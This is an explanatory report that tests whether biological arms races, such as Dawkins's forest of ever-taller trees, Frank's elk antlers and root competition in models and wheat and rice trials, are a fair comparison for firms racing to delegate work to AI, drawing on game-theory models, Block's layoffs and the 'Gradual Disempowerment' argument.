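# Tall trees, large antlers and the race to delegate to AI: how far the comparison holds

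## The comparison between biological arms races and delegation to AI

In an evolutionary arms race, competing organisms evolve in response to one another, and each side puts more resources into the contest over the generations. Cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, trees in a crowded forest become taller, and stags grow heavier antlers. Often no competitor gains a lasting lead, because they all escalate together. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe firms in much the same way. They say that each firm hands more of its work and decisions to AI systems because its rivals do, and that none can stop without falling behind. Biologists have studied arms races with models, experiments, field measurements and fossils, so a sound comparison would bring a good deal of evidence to a question about companies that is still new. Whether the comparison is sound depends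 on what the biological examples establish.

### The forest and the elk

In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins starts with a tall tree standing alone in a field. Its trunk seems pointless, because the tree could spread its crown over the ground, catch the same light and save the wood. A tall trunk helps only in a forest, where neighbours would shade a shorter tree. But the forest as a whole gains little from all that wood. Dawkins likens its canopy to a meadow on stilts, because it gathers sunlight at much the same rate as a prairie would.

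Dawkins then imagines a "Forest of Friendship", in which all the trees have agreed to stop at 10 feet instead of 100. One mutant grows slightly taller. As long as the other trees stay at 10 feet, the extra light more than makes up for the resources it puts into a taller trunk, so its descendants multiply. Once every tree is 11 feet tall, each has used resources to grow the additional foot but gets only the light it had before. A 12-foot mutant now has the advantage, and the trees keep getting taller. They stop at the height where the light gained from one more foot would no longer make up for the resources an individual tree needs to grow it. Later models express this stopping rule in equations. Nothing in the process returns the trees to the height that would be best for the forest as a whole.

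Dawkins offers this as a thought experiment, without measurements. It shows that waste can result even when each tree grows in a way that benefits it individually. It does not show how much of a real tree's trunk is due to competition with its neighbours.

The economist Robert Frank, in an essay adapted from his book *The Darwin Economy* (2011), makes a similar argument about bull elk. Bulls take several mates if they can, which leaves other bulls with none. In one species of seal where males also compete this way, Frank told the broadcaster Paul Solman, 4 percent of the males sire 88 percent of the offspring. Sexual selection favors traits that win mates, even where they reduce survival. In elk, on Frank's account, it has produced antlers that often span more than four feet, weigh more than forty pounds, and hamper a bull when wolves chase it into dense woodland. Since only relative size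 matters in a fight, Frank reasons, the bulls would have good reason to agree to halve every rack, because each fight would have the same winner and every bull could escape more easily. Field studies of deer give reasons to doubt parts of this example, but the argument does not depend on elk.

Frank does not think such races go on forever. In a 2015 interview with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin. Here's Why*, he pointed out that elk have four-foot antlers, not forty-foot ones. Selection sets a limit, but he argued that nobody should assume that this limit is the best one for the bulls.

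Frank also gives a counterexample, hawks' eyesight, which matters more for AI than the antlers do. A mutation that sharpened one hawk's eyesight helped it catch more prey, so the mutation spread. Practically all hawks now see superbly and none gains an edge over the others from it, but hawks as a whole hunt better. Frank compares this to Adam Smith's account of markets, in which a firm finds a cheaper method, rivals copy it, and the firm loses its lead but customers keep the lower price. The relative advantage disappears with both antlers and eyesight, but only eyesight leaves a lasting benefit. So a finding that firms copy one another's use of AI and that none pulls ahead would not be enough to show whether AI resembles the antlers or the eyesight.

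### The claim about firms

Delegation to AI means giving AI systems tasks or decisions that people in a firm used to handle. A prominent case is Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App. In February 2026 it announced layoffs of more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had changed how to run a company and that a much smaller team could do more with them. It also reported that the shares rose over 20 percent in premarket trading. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*. By August he was presenting the change as a model for other businesses and saying that Block now shipped products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes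 AI reorganization for financial services*).

AI may be only part of the reason for Block's layoffs. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged. Critics attributed the layoffs mainly to earlier over-hiring, and Dorsey responded publicly, as Fortune reported in March. When Block raised its profit outlook in November, Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, pointed to the strength of Cash App and steady consumer spending.

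In a delegation race, each firm delegates more to AI *because its rivals do*. Even by Dorsey's account, Block does not demonstrate this. He argued that the tools work and that other managers will notice. If a thousand firms separately discover that AI does a job more cheaply, they are each adopting a good tool for their own reasons. The jump in the share price is only a hint of how a race might start, since other boards can see what investors reward.

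*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that competition pushes institutions to delegate to AI. It first explains why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where nobody planned it, but that influence weakens if AI takes over the work.

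Competition drives the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would then lose ground to firms that cede control, and might go out of business. Other incentives also favour replacement. Copying an AI system costs far less than training an expert, and human labour is subject to taxes and safety rules that largely don't apply to AI. Firms and workers who expect automation also invest less in human skills, which makes automation harder to avoid.

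Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and stop the race, because the pressures spill over from one institution to another. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend their money on shaping policy and public opinion. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. All of this is a forecast based on incentives, not a measurement of how often cautious firms lose to less cautious ones.

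*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination in labour markets and AI governance, makes a still stronger version of the argument. It argues that a company or country that accelerates can take the market if its competitors hold back, and that it must accelerate or face elimination if they don't. Speeding up is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The paper presents this as plausible rather than proven, and it concerns the pace of AI generally, including competition between nations. Applied to delegation inside firms, the strongest form of the claim would be that delegating benefits each firm whatever its rivals do, that once all have delegated, no firm has gained on the others but every firm still bears the costs, and that a firm that steps back alone loses its market.

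### The vocabulary of races

In positional competition, the reward depends on how a competitor compares with its rivals. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, gives two hypothetical choices to show that rank matters more for houses than for holidays. The first is between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is larger than their neighbours'. The second is between four weeks of holiday while others get six and two weeks while others get one, and most people choose the four weeks. Frank credits the terms "positional" and "nonpositional" to the economist Fred Hirsch.

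An absolute cost is one that a competitor bears whatever its rivals do, such as the wood in a trunk. Races become wasteful when competitors bear an absolute cost for a positional reward. But Frank points out that two countries overspend on weapons only because falling behind in weapons is worse than falling behind in living standards. If rank mattered equally in both, the two pressures would offset each other and there would be no arms race.

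In evolutionary theory, invasion is the spread of a rare variant through a population because it does better than the common type, as the 11-foot tree does among 10-foot trees. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. A strategy in this sense need not involve thinking; a genetic tendency to grow to a certain height is one. In Dawkins's forest, ten feet is not an ESS, but the height at which the trees stop getting taller is. A stable outcome need not be good for anyone, and it need not involve everyone doing the same thing. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded that in contests between evenly placed animals the ESS is likely to be mixed, with different types living side by side or individuals varying their behaviour. Similarly, a market in which some firms delegate heavily to AI and others hardly at all could in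 principle be just as stable as one in which all firms delegate equally.

A tragedy of the commons occurs when each member of a group gains by taking more or competing harder, and this lowers the group yield, meaning what the whole stand, herd or market produces. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko explain in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology* (2007) that trees in a forest lose the savings that came from not competing, while the supply of sunlight stays the same. They add that one plant can take all of another's light without any tragedy, provided the winner then produces as much as the two would have produced together without competing. The waste therefore lies in growing trunks, rather than in one tree losing to another. They call a tragedy "component" when competition lowers the yield without ruining the resource, and "collapsing" when it destroys the resource entirely. Dawkins's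 forest is a component tragedy because the trees overbuild but the forest survives.

### Rivals, predators and prey

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), distinguish races within a species from races between species. They also distinguish symmetric races, in which both sides are after the same thing, from asymmetric ones, like the race between a cuckoo and the birds it tricks into raising its young. Stags competing for mates are in a symmetric race within a species, while cheetahs and gazelles are in an asymmetric race between species.

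The claim about firms concerns races like the one between stags. Two banks that delegate loan decisions to AI want the same customers and can copy each other's methods, so a practice that works for one can spread through the industry much as a variant spreads through a population. Fraudsters who use AI against a bank's AI defences are more like cheetahs chasing gazelles. Their contest with the bank may be just as expensive, and Dawkins finds the same futility in races between predators and prey. But better fraud methods do not spread to other banks, and a truce would have to bind parties who want opposite things. Races between predators and prey therefore provide little evidence about whether competing banks would do better if all of them delegated less.

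Trees fit the comparison slightly less well than stags do. Dawkins wrote in 2009 that trees compete with both their own and other species. In 1979, however, he and Krebs had thought symmetric races between species were unlikely to matter much, because competing species tend to diverge instead of escalating. Firms can diverge too, since a company that loses on speed may look for customers who want something else.

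### Competing for rank and passing on costs

Writers on AI also often use the word "race" for two economic structures without distinguishing them. In one, rewards depend on rank, and in the other, a competitor's private gain harms somebody else.

*Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) illustrates the rank structure with a job interview. Some candidates wear expensive tailored suits, which makes the others look worse, so the others buy expensive suits too. Every candidate then has the same chance of getting the job as before but has spent more money. Rankin and colleagues take the standard example of shifted costs, a shared pasture, from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from it, while everyone who grazes animals there shares the loss of grass.

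One way to tell the structures apart is to imagine that every competitor makes the same move at the same time. With the suits, the private benefit vanishes. If factories save money by dumping waste in a river, each keeps its saving and the people downstream get the dirty water. Work on AI contains both patterns. In a model of financial trading, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), the net trading advantage from AI falls to zero for the marginal institution while spending on AI keeps growing, because any institution that stops upgrading falls behind. In the main mechanism of *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a firm keeps the wages it saves while most of the resulting loss of consumer spending falls on its rivals.

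The usual vocabulary encourages this confusion. An externality is a harm or benefit of one party's action that falls on others, and Frank applies the word to the suits as well as to pollution. Rankin and colleagues apply "tragedy of the commons" to the forest as well as to the pasture. Halving all the antlers would not put any bull at a disadvantage in fights with other bulls, but halving all automation would give up real savings, and somebody would have to decide whether the harm avoided was worth more. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on harms that fall on others. It assumes that AI will do the work better, and the harm it describes is the loss of human influence along the way, which no single firm has to enter in its books. Tree trunks are poor evidence for that part of the argument, though they may be good evidence for the rest.

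### What the comparison requires

Four conditions have to hold before a delegation race deserves comparison with the forest.

1. The reward depends on relative standing. Customers, investors or contracts must go to the firm that is ahead, and being ahead must depend more on delegation than on the things a firm gives up for it. A firm that merely lowers its own costs, and would have done so without any rivals, does not meet this condition.

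2. The cost is absolute. Each firm must go on paying for its AI systems, or go on missing the expertise and oversight it gave up, however much its rivals delegate. If delegation is simply cheaper and no worse, there is no trunk to pay for.

3. The escalation creates little else of value. This is where Frank's hawks come in. Lower prices, better products or new medicines would count against the comparison even if no firm ended up ahead of any other.

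4. Nothing enforces restraint, which here means competing less hard than individual advantage would dictate, whether by agreement, enforcement or inherited trait. Rankin and colleagues list several things that hold competition back in nature, among them kinship and policing: worker insects, for instance, eat eggs that other workers lay. People have further means. Frank's example is the strip of huge, ugly roadside signs outside Ithaca, New York, where each business needed a sign that stood out from the ones beside it. Trees cannot pass a rule about height, but many towns have passed one about signs.

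## Mathematical models of the race for canopy height

Dawkins's imaginary trees stop growing when another foot of trunk would take more from a tree than the extra light would give back. Biologists have written versions of that rule as equations since at least the early 1980s. The equations help show how much of a forest's production the race uses up and what would reduce that amount, which the thought experiment leaves open. They come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Trees don't choose their height, but natural selection has much the same effect, because the trees whose height brings the greatest net benefit leave the most offspring.

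### A worked example

This example is only an illustration. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and describe no real forest. Suppose that a tree with no trunk, among neighbours with no trunks, earns a return of 1, counted in whatever it can spend on growth and seeds. A tree of height h, whose neighbours all have height H, then nets

1 + s(h − H) − ch²/2

The middle term is the positional reward, the light that the tree gains by standing above its neighbours or loses by standing below them, and s is the value of each metre of difference. The last term subtracts the wood needed for the trunk, which depends only on the tree's own height. The amount of wood grows with the square of the height because a taller trunk must also be thicker, so the tenth metre takes more wood than the first.

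If s is 0.1 and c is 0.01, with heights in metres, each extra metre adds light worth 0.1. The first metre of trunk subtracts only 0.005, so a one-metre mutant in a trunkless stand nets 1.095 and its descendants spread. The tenth metre subtracts 0.095, which is less than the light it adds. The eleventh subtracts 0.105, so the trees stop at 10 metres. In general, a small increase in height at height h adds s per metre and subtracts ch per metre, and the two are equal at a height of s/c.

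That height is an ESS. When every tree is 10 metres tall, no tree stands above another, so the middle term is zero and each tree nets 0.5. A mutant of either 9 or 11 metres would net 0.495, so neither can invade. In general, the net return at the stable height is 1 − s²/(2c). In this example, the trees have lost half their return and get no more light than they started with.

If only two heights are possible, zero and 10 metres, the returns to a single tree are these:

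| | Neighbours short | Neighbours tall |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree is short** | 1 | 0 |
| **Tree is tall** | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A tree does better by growing tall whether its neighbours are tall or short, and a tree that stays short among tall neighbours ends up with nothing. Yet all the trees would do better if they all stayed short. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

The loss depends heavily on s, the value of a metre of advantage. If s is halved, the trees stop at 5 metres and keep 0.875 of the original return, which cuts the loss by three quarters. If s rises above about 0.141, the net return at the stable height is negative and the stand cannot sustain itself.

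Changing c, which sets the resources needed to build wood, has a less obvious effect. With s back at 0.1, doubling c also stops the trees at 5 metres, and each tree nets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Every tree is better off because being shorter saves more resources than the increase in c uses up. Halving c makes the trees grow to 20 metres, where they net nothing.

In the formula, the best height is 10 metres whether the neighbours stand at 2 metres or 20, whereas a tree in Dawkins's forest needs only to be a little taller than its neighbours. Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016), in *On strategies of plant behaviour*, express Dawkins's version as a rule that the best height is the neighbours' height plus whatever margin gets the tree out of the shade. Under that rule alone, the trees would grow for ever. They stop because taller trees must maintain more unproductive tissue and carry water further,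 and at some height these burdens outweigh the benefit. The increasing burden of height limits growth in both versions, but only in Dawkins's do trees grow because their neighbours have grown. As in the formula, a firm could overspend on AI for the sake of its standing without responding to a rival's latest move.

### From forest herbs to forest trees

Thomas Givnish published one of the early models in *On the Adaptive Significance of Leaf Height in Forest Herbs* (1982). A herb that holds its leaves higher escapes some of its neighbours' shade but must put more of its growth into stem, which leaves less for the leaves. Where herbs are sparse, there is little shade to escape and a tall stem is mostly wasted, so the stable height should increase with the density of cover. Givnish tested this prediction on forest herbs and found that leaves were higher where cover was denser.

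Iwasa, Cohen and Leon (1985), in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games*, assumed that each tree has the height that maximises its net production, given the light that the surrounding trees leave it. Competition in their model is one-sided because leaves shade only those below them. When all the trees are the same height, that height increases with the number of trees and with the leaves on each tree. It decreases, as s/c does, when a given amount of wood takes more of a tree's production. It also decreases as crowns become thicker, presumably because a slight advantage in height lifts only part of a thick crown out of the neighbours' shade.

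In a second game, Iwasa and colleagues let each tree distribute its leaves freely along its trunk. A lone tree did best with a hemispherical crown. In denser stands the leaves moved upward, but each tree kept some foliage all the way to the ground. However, satellite data cited in *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* (Lindh, Falster and colleagues, 2018) show that top-heavy trees, with very little growth near the ground, dominate most real forests. Iwasa and colleagues suggested several reasons why real trees might drop their lowest leaves, but their model does not produce this loss by itself.

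Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, reviewed 14 models of competition for height. They concluded that arms races explain the vertical structure of the world's vegetation, which is inefficient for plant growth. The models predicted that vegetation would be taller on sites with more leaf area per square metre of ground, and that plants would put everything into height before reproducing.

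But most vegetation contains plants of many heights, and only one of the 14 models predicted a stable mixture. Lindh and colleagues identify it as the model by Iwasa and colleagues, in which trees of different heights can coexist with equal success if their crowns are thin enough. Falster and Westoby suspected that the other models lacked the processes that keep different heights together, such as storms and fires that leave patches of forest at different ages.

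A tree can also drop out of the race. In the simulations of *A tree's quest for light* (2020), a tree benefits from growing up to the canopy only if the canopy is below a critical height, which differs between species. Under a taller canopy, the tree does better to widen its crown and live in the shade. A tall canopy can therefore produce an understorey of trees that never compete for the top. At the stable height in the worked example, a short tree gets nothing, so no such understorey can exist. The example therefore exaggerates how completely a race forces every competitor to take part. It is unknown how well the simulated growth paths match real ones, because the study's literature search found no published record of trees growing towards increasing light that included measurements of light as well as height and crown size.

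These results show waste only if the winning strategy is not the most productive one. In *Evolutionarily stable strategy carbon allocation to foliage, wood, and fine roots*, Dybzinski, Farrior and colleagues (2011) found this to be the case in a model of how trees divide their carbon. The stable division does not give the fastest growth when all the trees in a stand share it, but it wins because it creates conditions in which every other division does worse. Data from 152 stands supported another of the model's predictions, which surprised the researchers, that trees mainly trade fine roots against wood rather than against leaves. The data are good evidence that the model describes real trade-offs, but weaker evidence about waste, because nobody can observe the same stands without competition.

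### Light that neighbours cannot take

In the worked example, the taller tree gets all the light at stake. Real plants share only some of their light, and Farrior (2014), in *Competitive optimization models, attempting to understand the diversity of life*, uses two hypothetical plant communities to show how much this matters. In both, a plant's reproduction equals the light it takes up minus a penalty for its height.

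Plants in one community share their light completely. At first all are short and reproduce at the maximum rate. Taller plants then invade in turn, as in Dawkins's forest. The first invasion halves reproduction. After the second, growing tall uses up everything the plants gain from the light, so none reproduce. Farrior calls this a complete tragedy of the commons. In the worked example, by contrast, the trees stop getting taller at half their original return because added height takes more and more resources.

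Plants in the other community share only half their light. The rest reaches ground that each plant has to itself, where growing taller shades only the plant's own leaves. An invader therefore gets half the benefit it would get if all the light were shared. The plants still grow taller at first, but the invasions stop when reproduction is down to half its maximum, because a taller plant would no longer gain enough light to make up for the resources its extra height requires.

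So private light does not prevent the race, but it limits how much the race can consume. A tree gains nothing by investing more than it needs to collect light that no rival can reach. For a firm, the nearest equivalent of private light would be customers whom no competitor could lure away.

Farrior regards the fully shared case as too simple for real plants, which must gain more from light, water and nutrients than they use up in acquiring them. Partial privacy appears to matter in a more realistic model that van Loon and colleagues built for soybeans, which compete through leaf area rather than height. The model's predictions matched the plants' response to added carbon dioxide and were particularly sensitive to how far neighbouring plants overlap. Farrior doubts that privacy matters much underground, since the roots of neighbouring plants often overlap a great deal. The next section covers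 experiments on crops, which test for overinvestment more directly.

Diminishing returns and fluctuating supply also limit the tragedy. If each additional unit of a resource benefits a plant less than the one before, only the last unit has to bring no net benefit, and the plant still gains from the earlier ones. Where water supply fluctuates, the tragedy is confined to dry periods, because no plant gains by taking more than its neighbour during a wet spell.

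More plentiful resources can intensify the race or weaken it, depending on what limits it. If private light is the limit, brighter light makes each captured share more valuable, and the plants put more into competing until the extra growth uses up as much as it gains. If diminishing returns are the limit, extra resources make capturing a neighbour's share less worthwhile, and the plants put less into competing. Anyone forecasting how firms would respond to cheaper AI or higher profits would have to know what limits them now.

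### Why light is worse than nitrogen

Roots and stems both compete, but a root has no equivalent of standing above its neighbour. Each unit of root has about the same access to the surrounding nutrients, whichever plant it belongs to, while a taller plant takes far more than its share of the light. Morris, Lundberg and Brown put both kinds of competition into one equation. If a plant invests v and each of the other N − 1 plants in its neighbourhood invests u, its share of what they collectively harvest is

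vᵅ / (vᵅ + (N − 1)uᵅ)

When α is 1, a plant with a tenth of the roots gets a tenth of the nutrients. When α is above 1, the plant that invests more gets a disproportionately large share, as taller plants do with light. A plant's net return is its share of the harvest minus the resources it invests and a fixed loss from other causes.

A plant's new roots collect some nutrients that no other plant would have collected and some that a neighbour would have. The plant benefits equally from both, but only the first kind adds to the collective harvest. When α is 1, the value of new roots to a plant is a weighted average of the amount they add to the total harvest, with a weight of 1/N, and the average harvest per unit of root, which gets the remaining weight. A plant on its own has N equal to 1, so it grows only as much root as adds to the total. In a neighbourhood of ten, the average harvest per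 unit of root gets nine tenths of the weight. Because more roots bring diminishing returns, this average is always higher than the amount new roots add to the total. The plants therefore overproduce roots and have less left for seed.

When α is above 1, it multiplies the part that falls on the average. Morris and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the plants already harvest everything and further investment only moves resources from one plant to another. Suppose, for illustration, that the total harvest is 100 units and each plant loses 1 unit to other causes. If none competed, the harvest could support 100 plants. With α at 1, the equations give a stable population of 10 plants that spend 90 units on competing. With α at 2, about two plants remain and spend 98 units. Morris and colleagues therefore expect one-sided competition for light to produce a few large trees, with most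 of their resources tied up in stem and leaves.

The same equation covers both Frank's hawks and his elk, because it separates growth in the total from transfers within it. At one extreme, everything a competitor gains is taken from others. At the other, new investment mostly enlarges the harvest, and competing plants would do little harm to one another. How close a real contest is to either extreme has to be measured, because the equation doesn't determine it.

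### Trunks against roots in a simulated forest

A tree that competes for both light and nitrogen has to divide its carbon between its trunk and its fine roots. Weng, Dybzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Competition alters predicted forest carbon cycle responses to nitrogen availability*, simulated this division with soil, vegetation and weather data from Harvard Forest in Massachusetts. In their model, trees above a certain height get full sun and cast shade on everything below them. Each tree takes up nitrogen in proportion to its share of the fine roots. The simulated trees differed only in their ratio of fine-root area to leaf area, which ranged from 1 to 8. A higher ratio meant more root and less trunk.

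Weng and colleagues compared two kinds of run. In one, every tree in the forest had the same ratio, so none could gain by having a different one. In the other, eight types of tree started together, and one type displaced the rest over the centuries. They repeated the comparison at eight levels of soil nitrogen and two concentrations of carbon dioxide, 380 and 580 parts per million. They averaged the results over years 1400 to 1800 of each run, after the forests had settled.

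The two kinds of run gave opposite results for the effect of richer soil on wood. At 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the winning ratio fell from 5.5 on the poorest soil to 2 on the richest, so richer soil favoured trees with proportionally less root and more trunk. In forests with a fixed ratio, the share of carbon going to wood fell as soil became richer, because wood needs little nitrogen and the model directs more carbon to it when nitrogen is short.

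Competition produces the reversal. On poor soil, a tree that grows fewer roots than its neighbours loses nitrogen to them, so the successful types grow far more root than would maximise the forest's biomass. As nitrogen becomes plentiful, competition for it matters less and competition for light matters more. Relieving the nitrogen shortage does not end the race here, because trees put the carbon they no longer need for roots into taller trunks.

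Extra carbon dioxide had the opposite effect. At 580 parts per million, the winning ratio was higher at every level of nitrogen, from 8 on the poorest soil to 3 on the richest. A tree gets no more nitrogen from extra root once its neighbours have grown more root too, but a tree that did not keep up would get less than before. Every fixed type in the simulation put more carbon into wood when carbon dioxide rose, but competition replaced those types with ones that grew more root, which reduced the expected gain in biomass.

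Net production, however, was similar in the two kinds of run. Competition in this model mainly changes where the carbon goes, and whether that is a loss depends on what is measured. Wood that a tree grows only to keep up with its neighbours adds nothing to the stand's seed production, but keeps carbon out of the atmosphere.

Weng and colleagues simulated a single site but did not fit their model to observations there, because none exist for such long-term patterns. They checked its general predictions against forest surveys and experiments, which also show, for example, that trees grow more wood relative to roots on fertile sites and that extra carbon dioxide increases root growth. The results still depend heavily on the model's details. In a closely related model from 2015, the effect of carbon dioxide on biomass hardly depends on nitrogen, whereas in Weng and colleagues' model it grows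 with nitrogen. They traced the difference to one assumption, whether the nitrogen content of fine roots can vary.

*Forest productivity and carbon storage under climate change* (Dybzinski, 2017) reports a milder result from a forest model run with and without competition between trees. Without competition, the trees matched their growth to the available resources. Both versions predicted the same direction of change, for instance that a longer growing season means more foliage, but the amounts differed two- to fivefold. Dybzinski's noncompeting trees could adjust to their surroundings, while Weng and colleagues' fixed types kept the same ratio of root to leaf everywhere. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, though the models differ in other ways too.

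Dybzinski's result weakens some of the evidence for height races. A model without a race, once tuned, may fit data showing that trees grow taller where light is scarcer or grow more roots where nitrogen is scarcer. Dybzinski warns that such a model could fit present conditions but fail under new ones. Data on companies present the same problem, because both a race and ordinary good management would lead firms to use more AI as it becomes cheaper.

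### Height without rivals

Some height would benefit a tree even if no neighbour shaded it. Wind carries seeds further from a high branch than from a low one. Lindh and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that, for plants standing alone, a tall cone intercepts light better than a low one unless the sun is directly overhead. Dawkins's solitary tree would therefore not always do best by spreading over the ground, and it is wrong to count every metre of trunk as waste, as the worked example does.

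The objection lowers the estimate of waste, but trees still race for height. Without competition for light, they would grow to the height that best suits seed dispersal and sunlight. Competition pushes them higher, and only the extra height is due to the race. (The report later applies the same formula to firms, with a productive benefit added.) Even the benefit to seeds may be partly positional, since seeds that travel further often land in gaps that another tree's seeds would have filled.

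Comparing trees in a crowd with trees grown alone may not measure the whole excess, because trees grow tall even in isolation, as Weng and colleagues point out. If past competition has built much of their height into their genes, the comparison detects only the part that a tree adjusts during its own life and misses the part it inherits. Dybzinski thinks the inherited part is large, and that real trees massively overinvest in wood compared with a hypothetical tree that evolved without competition for height. This claim rests on models because nobody can grow such a tree.

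### When only the nearest neighbours count

Most of the models above treat a tree's surroundings as an average of the whole stand. Xiao, Chen and Wang (2007), in *Does the ESS height of plant population still exist*, gave each plant a position and let it compete only with the plants around it. Their simulated population had no stable height. Even when all the plants grew to the height that is the ESS in the averaged models, plants of other heights could still invade.

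This is a serious objection to the idea that a forest settles at one predictable height. But the successful invaders were shorter than the supposedly stable height, so the result does not point towards endless escalation, and averaging may make the race look more severe than it is. Morris, Lundberg and Brown's root equation suggests a possible reason. It gives growth in the total harvest half the weight when a neighbourhood contains two plants, but only a hundredth when it contains a hundred, so a plant with few neighbours has less to gain from taking their share. Xiao and colleagues concluded that models of plant form should represent local interactions explicitly, and that biologists should treat the response to shade as a trait of the individual plant, not the whole population.

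## Growth and breeding experiments with plants and hens

Nobody can grow a tree whose ancestors never competed for light. Crops come closer to such a plant, because breeders have spent generations selecting them for the yield of a whole field. They are also easier to study than trees, since a researcher can weigh their roots, count their seeds and sow the next generation within a year.

The basic test grows plant varieties in pure stands and in mixtures. The harvest from a pure stand, where every plant belongs to one variety, measures group yield. Each variety's share of the harvest from a mixture, where several grow side by side, measures its competitive success. If competitive success conflicts with group yield, the varieties that win in mixtures should yield poorly in pure stands.

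### Winning in a mixture and yielding alone

Jennings and de Jesus ran this test on five varieties of rice in 1968. Their results are summarised in *Competition among Wild Rice, Landrace, Improved Cultivar and F1 Hybrid Rice* (Joshi, Gyawali and colleagues, 2017). After a year of propagation, three short varieties had almost vanished from the mixture and two tall, leafy ones dominated it. In pure stands the ranking was exactly reversed. In related work, Jennings and Aquino traced the tall plants' advantage to light. Tall and short rice hardly competed for the first 50 to 60 days, but after that the tall plants intercepted more of it.

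Joshi and colleagues cite three other early studies, two of barley and one of soybeans, which also found that strong competitors in mixtures tended to yield less in pure stands.

Joshi and colleagues also ran their own small trial in Nepal, with wild rice and cultivated rice in alternate rows. An improved variety produced 165 grams of grain per two rows when grown alone and 69 grams next to the wild rice. The wild rice's yield also fell, from 54 grams to 26, so it did not gain what the cultivated rice lost. The plots were small and had only two replicates each, so the drop in the wild rice's yield could be chance.

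Older trials gave mixed results on whether poor crop varieties can be strong competitors. In a soybean mixture from the 1950s, a sprawling variety that was poorly adapted to the area made up 70 percent of the plants within five years, while a well-adapted one died out. But a barley study from 1938 found that poor crop varieties were also poor competitors.

An experiment with two wheats shows in more detail how a variety can win and yield less. Zhu and Zhang (2013), in *Donald's Ideotype and Growth Redundancy*, compared a landrace, meaning a traditional local variety, with a modern variety released in 2000. Both came from the dry north-west of China. Each pot held four plants, and the proportions of the two varieties differed from pot to pot. Dividing the seed harvest by the number of plants gives these averages:

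| Grams of seed per plant | With its own variety only | Two plants of each variety |
|---|---|---|
| **Old landrace** | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| **Modern variety** | 1.32 | 1.12 |

The landrace gained about a third when grown beside the modern variety, and the modern variety lost about 15 percent when grown beside the landrace. In pure stands, the landrace had 3.5 times as much root as the modern variety and more total mass, but less seed. Its extra growth went into collecting water and nutrients, which gave it no advantage when all its neighbours did the same.

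The mixed pots yielded 5.20 grams in total, against 5.28 grams from pots of the modern variety alone, so mixing did little damage in a single season. In general, mixtures of varieties yield 2 to 5 percent more than expected from their pure stands, and they also slow the spread of disease (Montazeaud, Roumet and colleagues, 2025, *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat*). The damage comes from resowing the mixed harvest. Zhu and Zhang found that when the modern variety made up 75, 50 and 25 percent of the plants, it produced 65, 41 and 20 percent of the seeds. If those proportions held from year to year, and all seeds were equally likely to grow, the modern variety would fall from three quarters of the field to about one quarter in six harvests, and the yield would fall towards that of the landrace.

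Zhu and Zhang caution that one old and one modern variety make a very small sample. The landrace also lacked awns, the bristles on an ear of wheat, which may affect yield. But *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* (Zhu, Weiner and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern for a different pair grown in a field in Gansu province. The researchers calculated how much each variety produced in an even mixture as a fraction of what it produced alone. A variety whose plants did equally well in both would score 0.5. The landrace scored 0.73 and the modern variety 0.30.

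The same researchers grew eight wheat varieties released over about a hundred years, at the normal sowing density and at half that density. At the normal density, the newer the variety, the more stem, leaf and grain it produced. At half density, the newer varieties produced less than the older ones. The newer varieties had less root at both densities. The reversal at half density suggests that breeders had produced plants that lose less growth to competition when crowded but use open space less well, since a general improvement should have shown up at both densities.

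### Why the weakest competitors are not the best crop

Competitive success does not always lower group yield. In 2017 Jacob Weiner, a plant ecologist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues tested the relation across 35 varieties of spring wheat. They grew each variety both in mixtures and in pure stands, then plotted the yield of each pure stand against the yield of that variety's individual plants in mixture. Pure-stand yield peaked among intermediate competitors and was lower for both weaker and stronger ones. The varieties with the most productive stands yielded on average 35 percent more than the most competitive varieties.

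Weiner's *Looking in the Wrong Direction for Higher-Yielding Crop Genotypes* (2019) draws a distinction that helps explain the hump. Some traits benefit both the individual plant and the stand. A wheat plant that copes badly with drought or cold, for example, will do equally poorly in a mixture and among its own kind. Among the weakest competitors, then, greater success in mixture tends to go with a better crop. Other traits, such as a taller stem or a wider spread of shallow roots, raise one plant's yield by lowering its neighbours'. Plants near the top of the ranking probably all function well and differ mainly in how much they take from one another, so further success comes at the stand's expense.

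The root equation in the previous section gives the same shape, because each new root adds less to the total harvest as the soil fills with roots.

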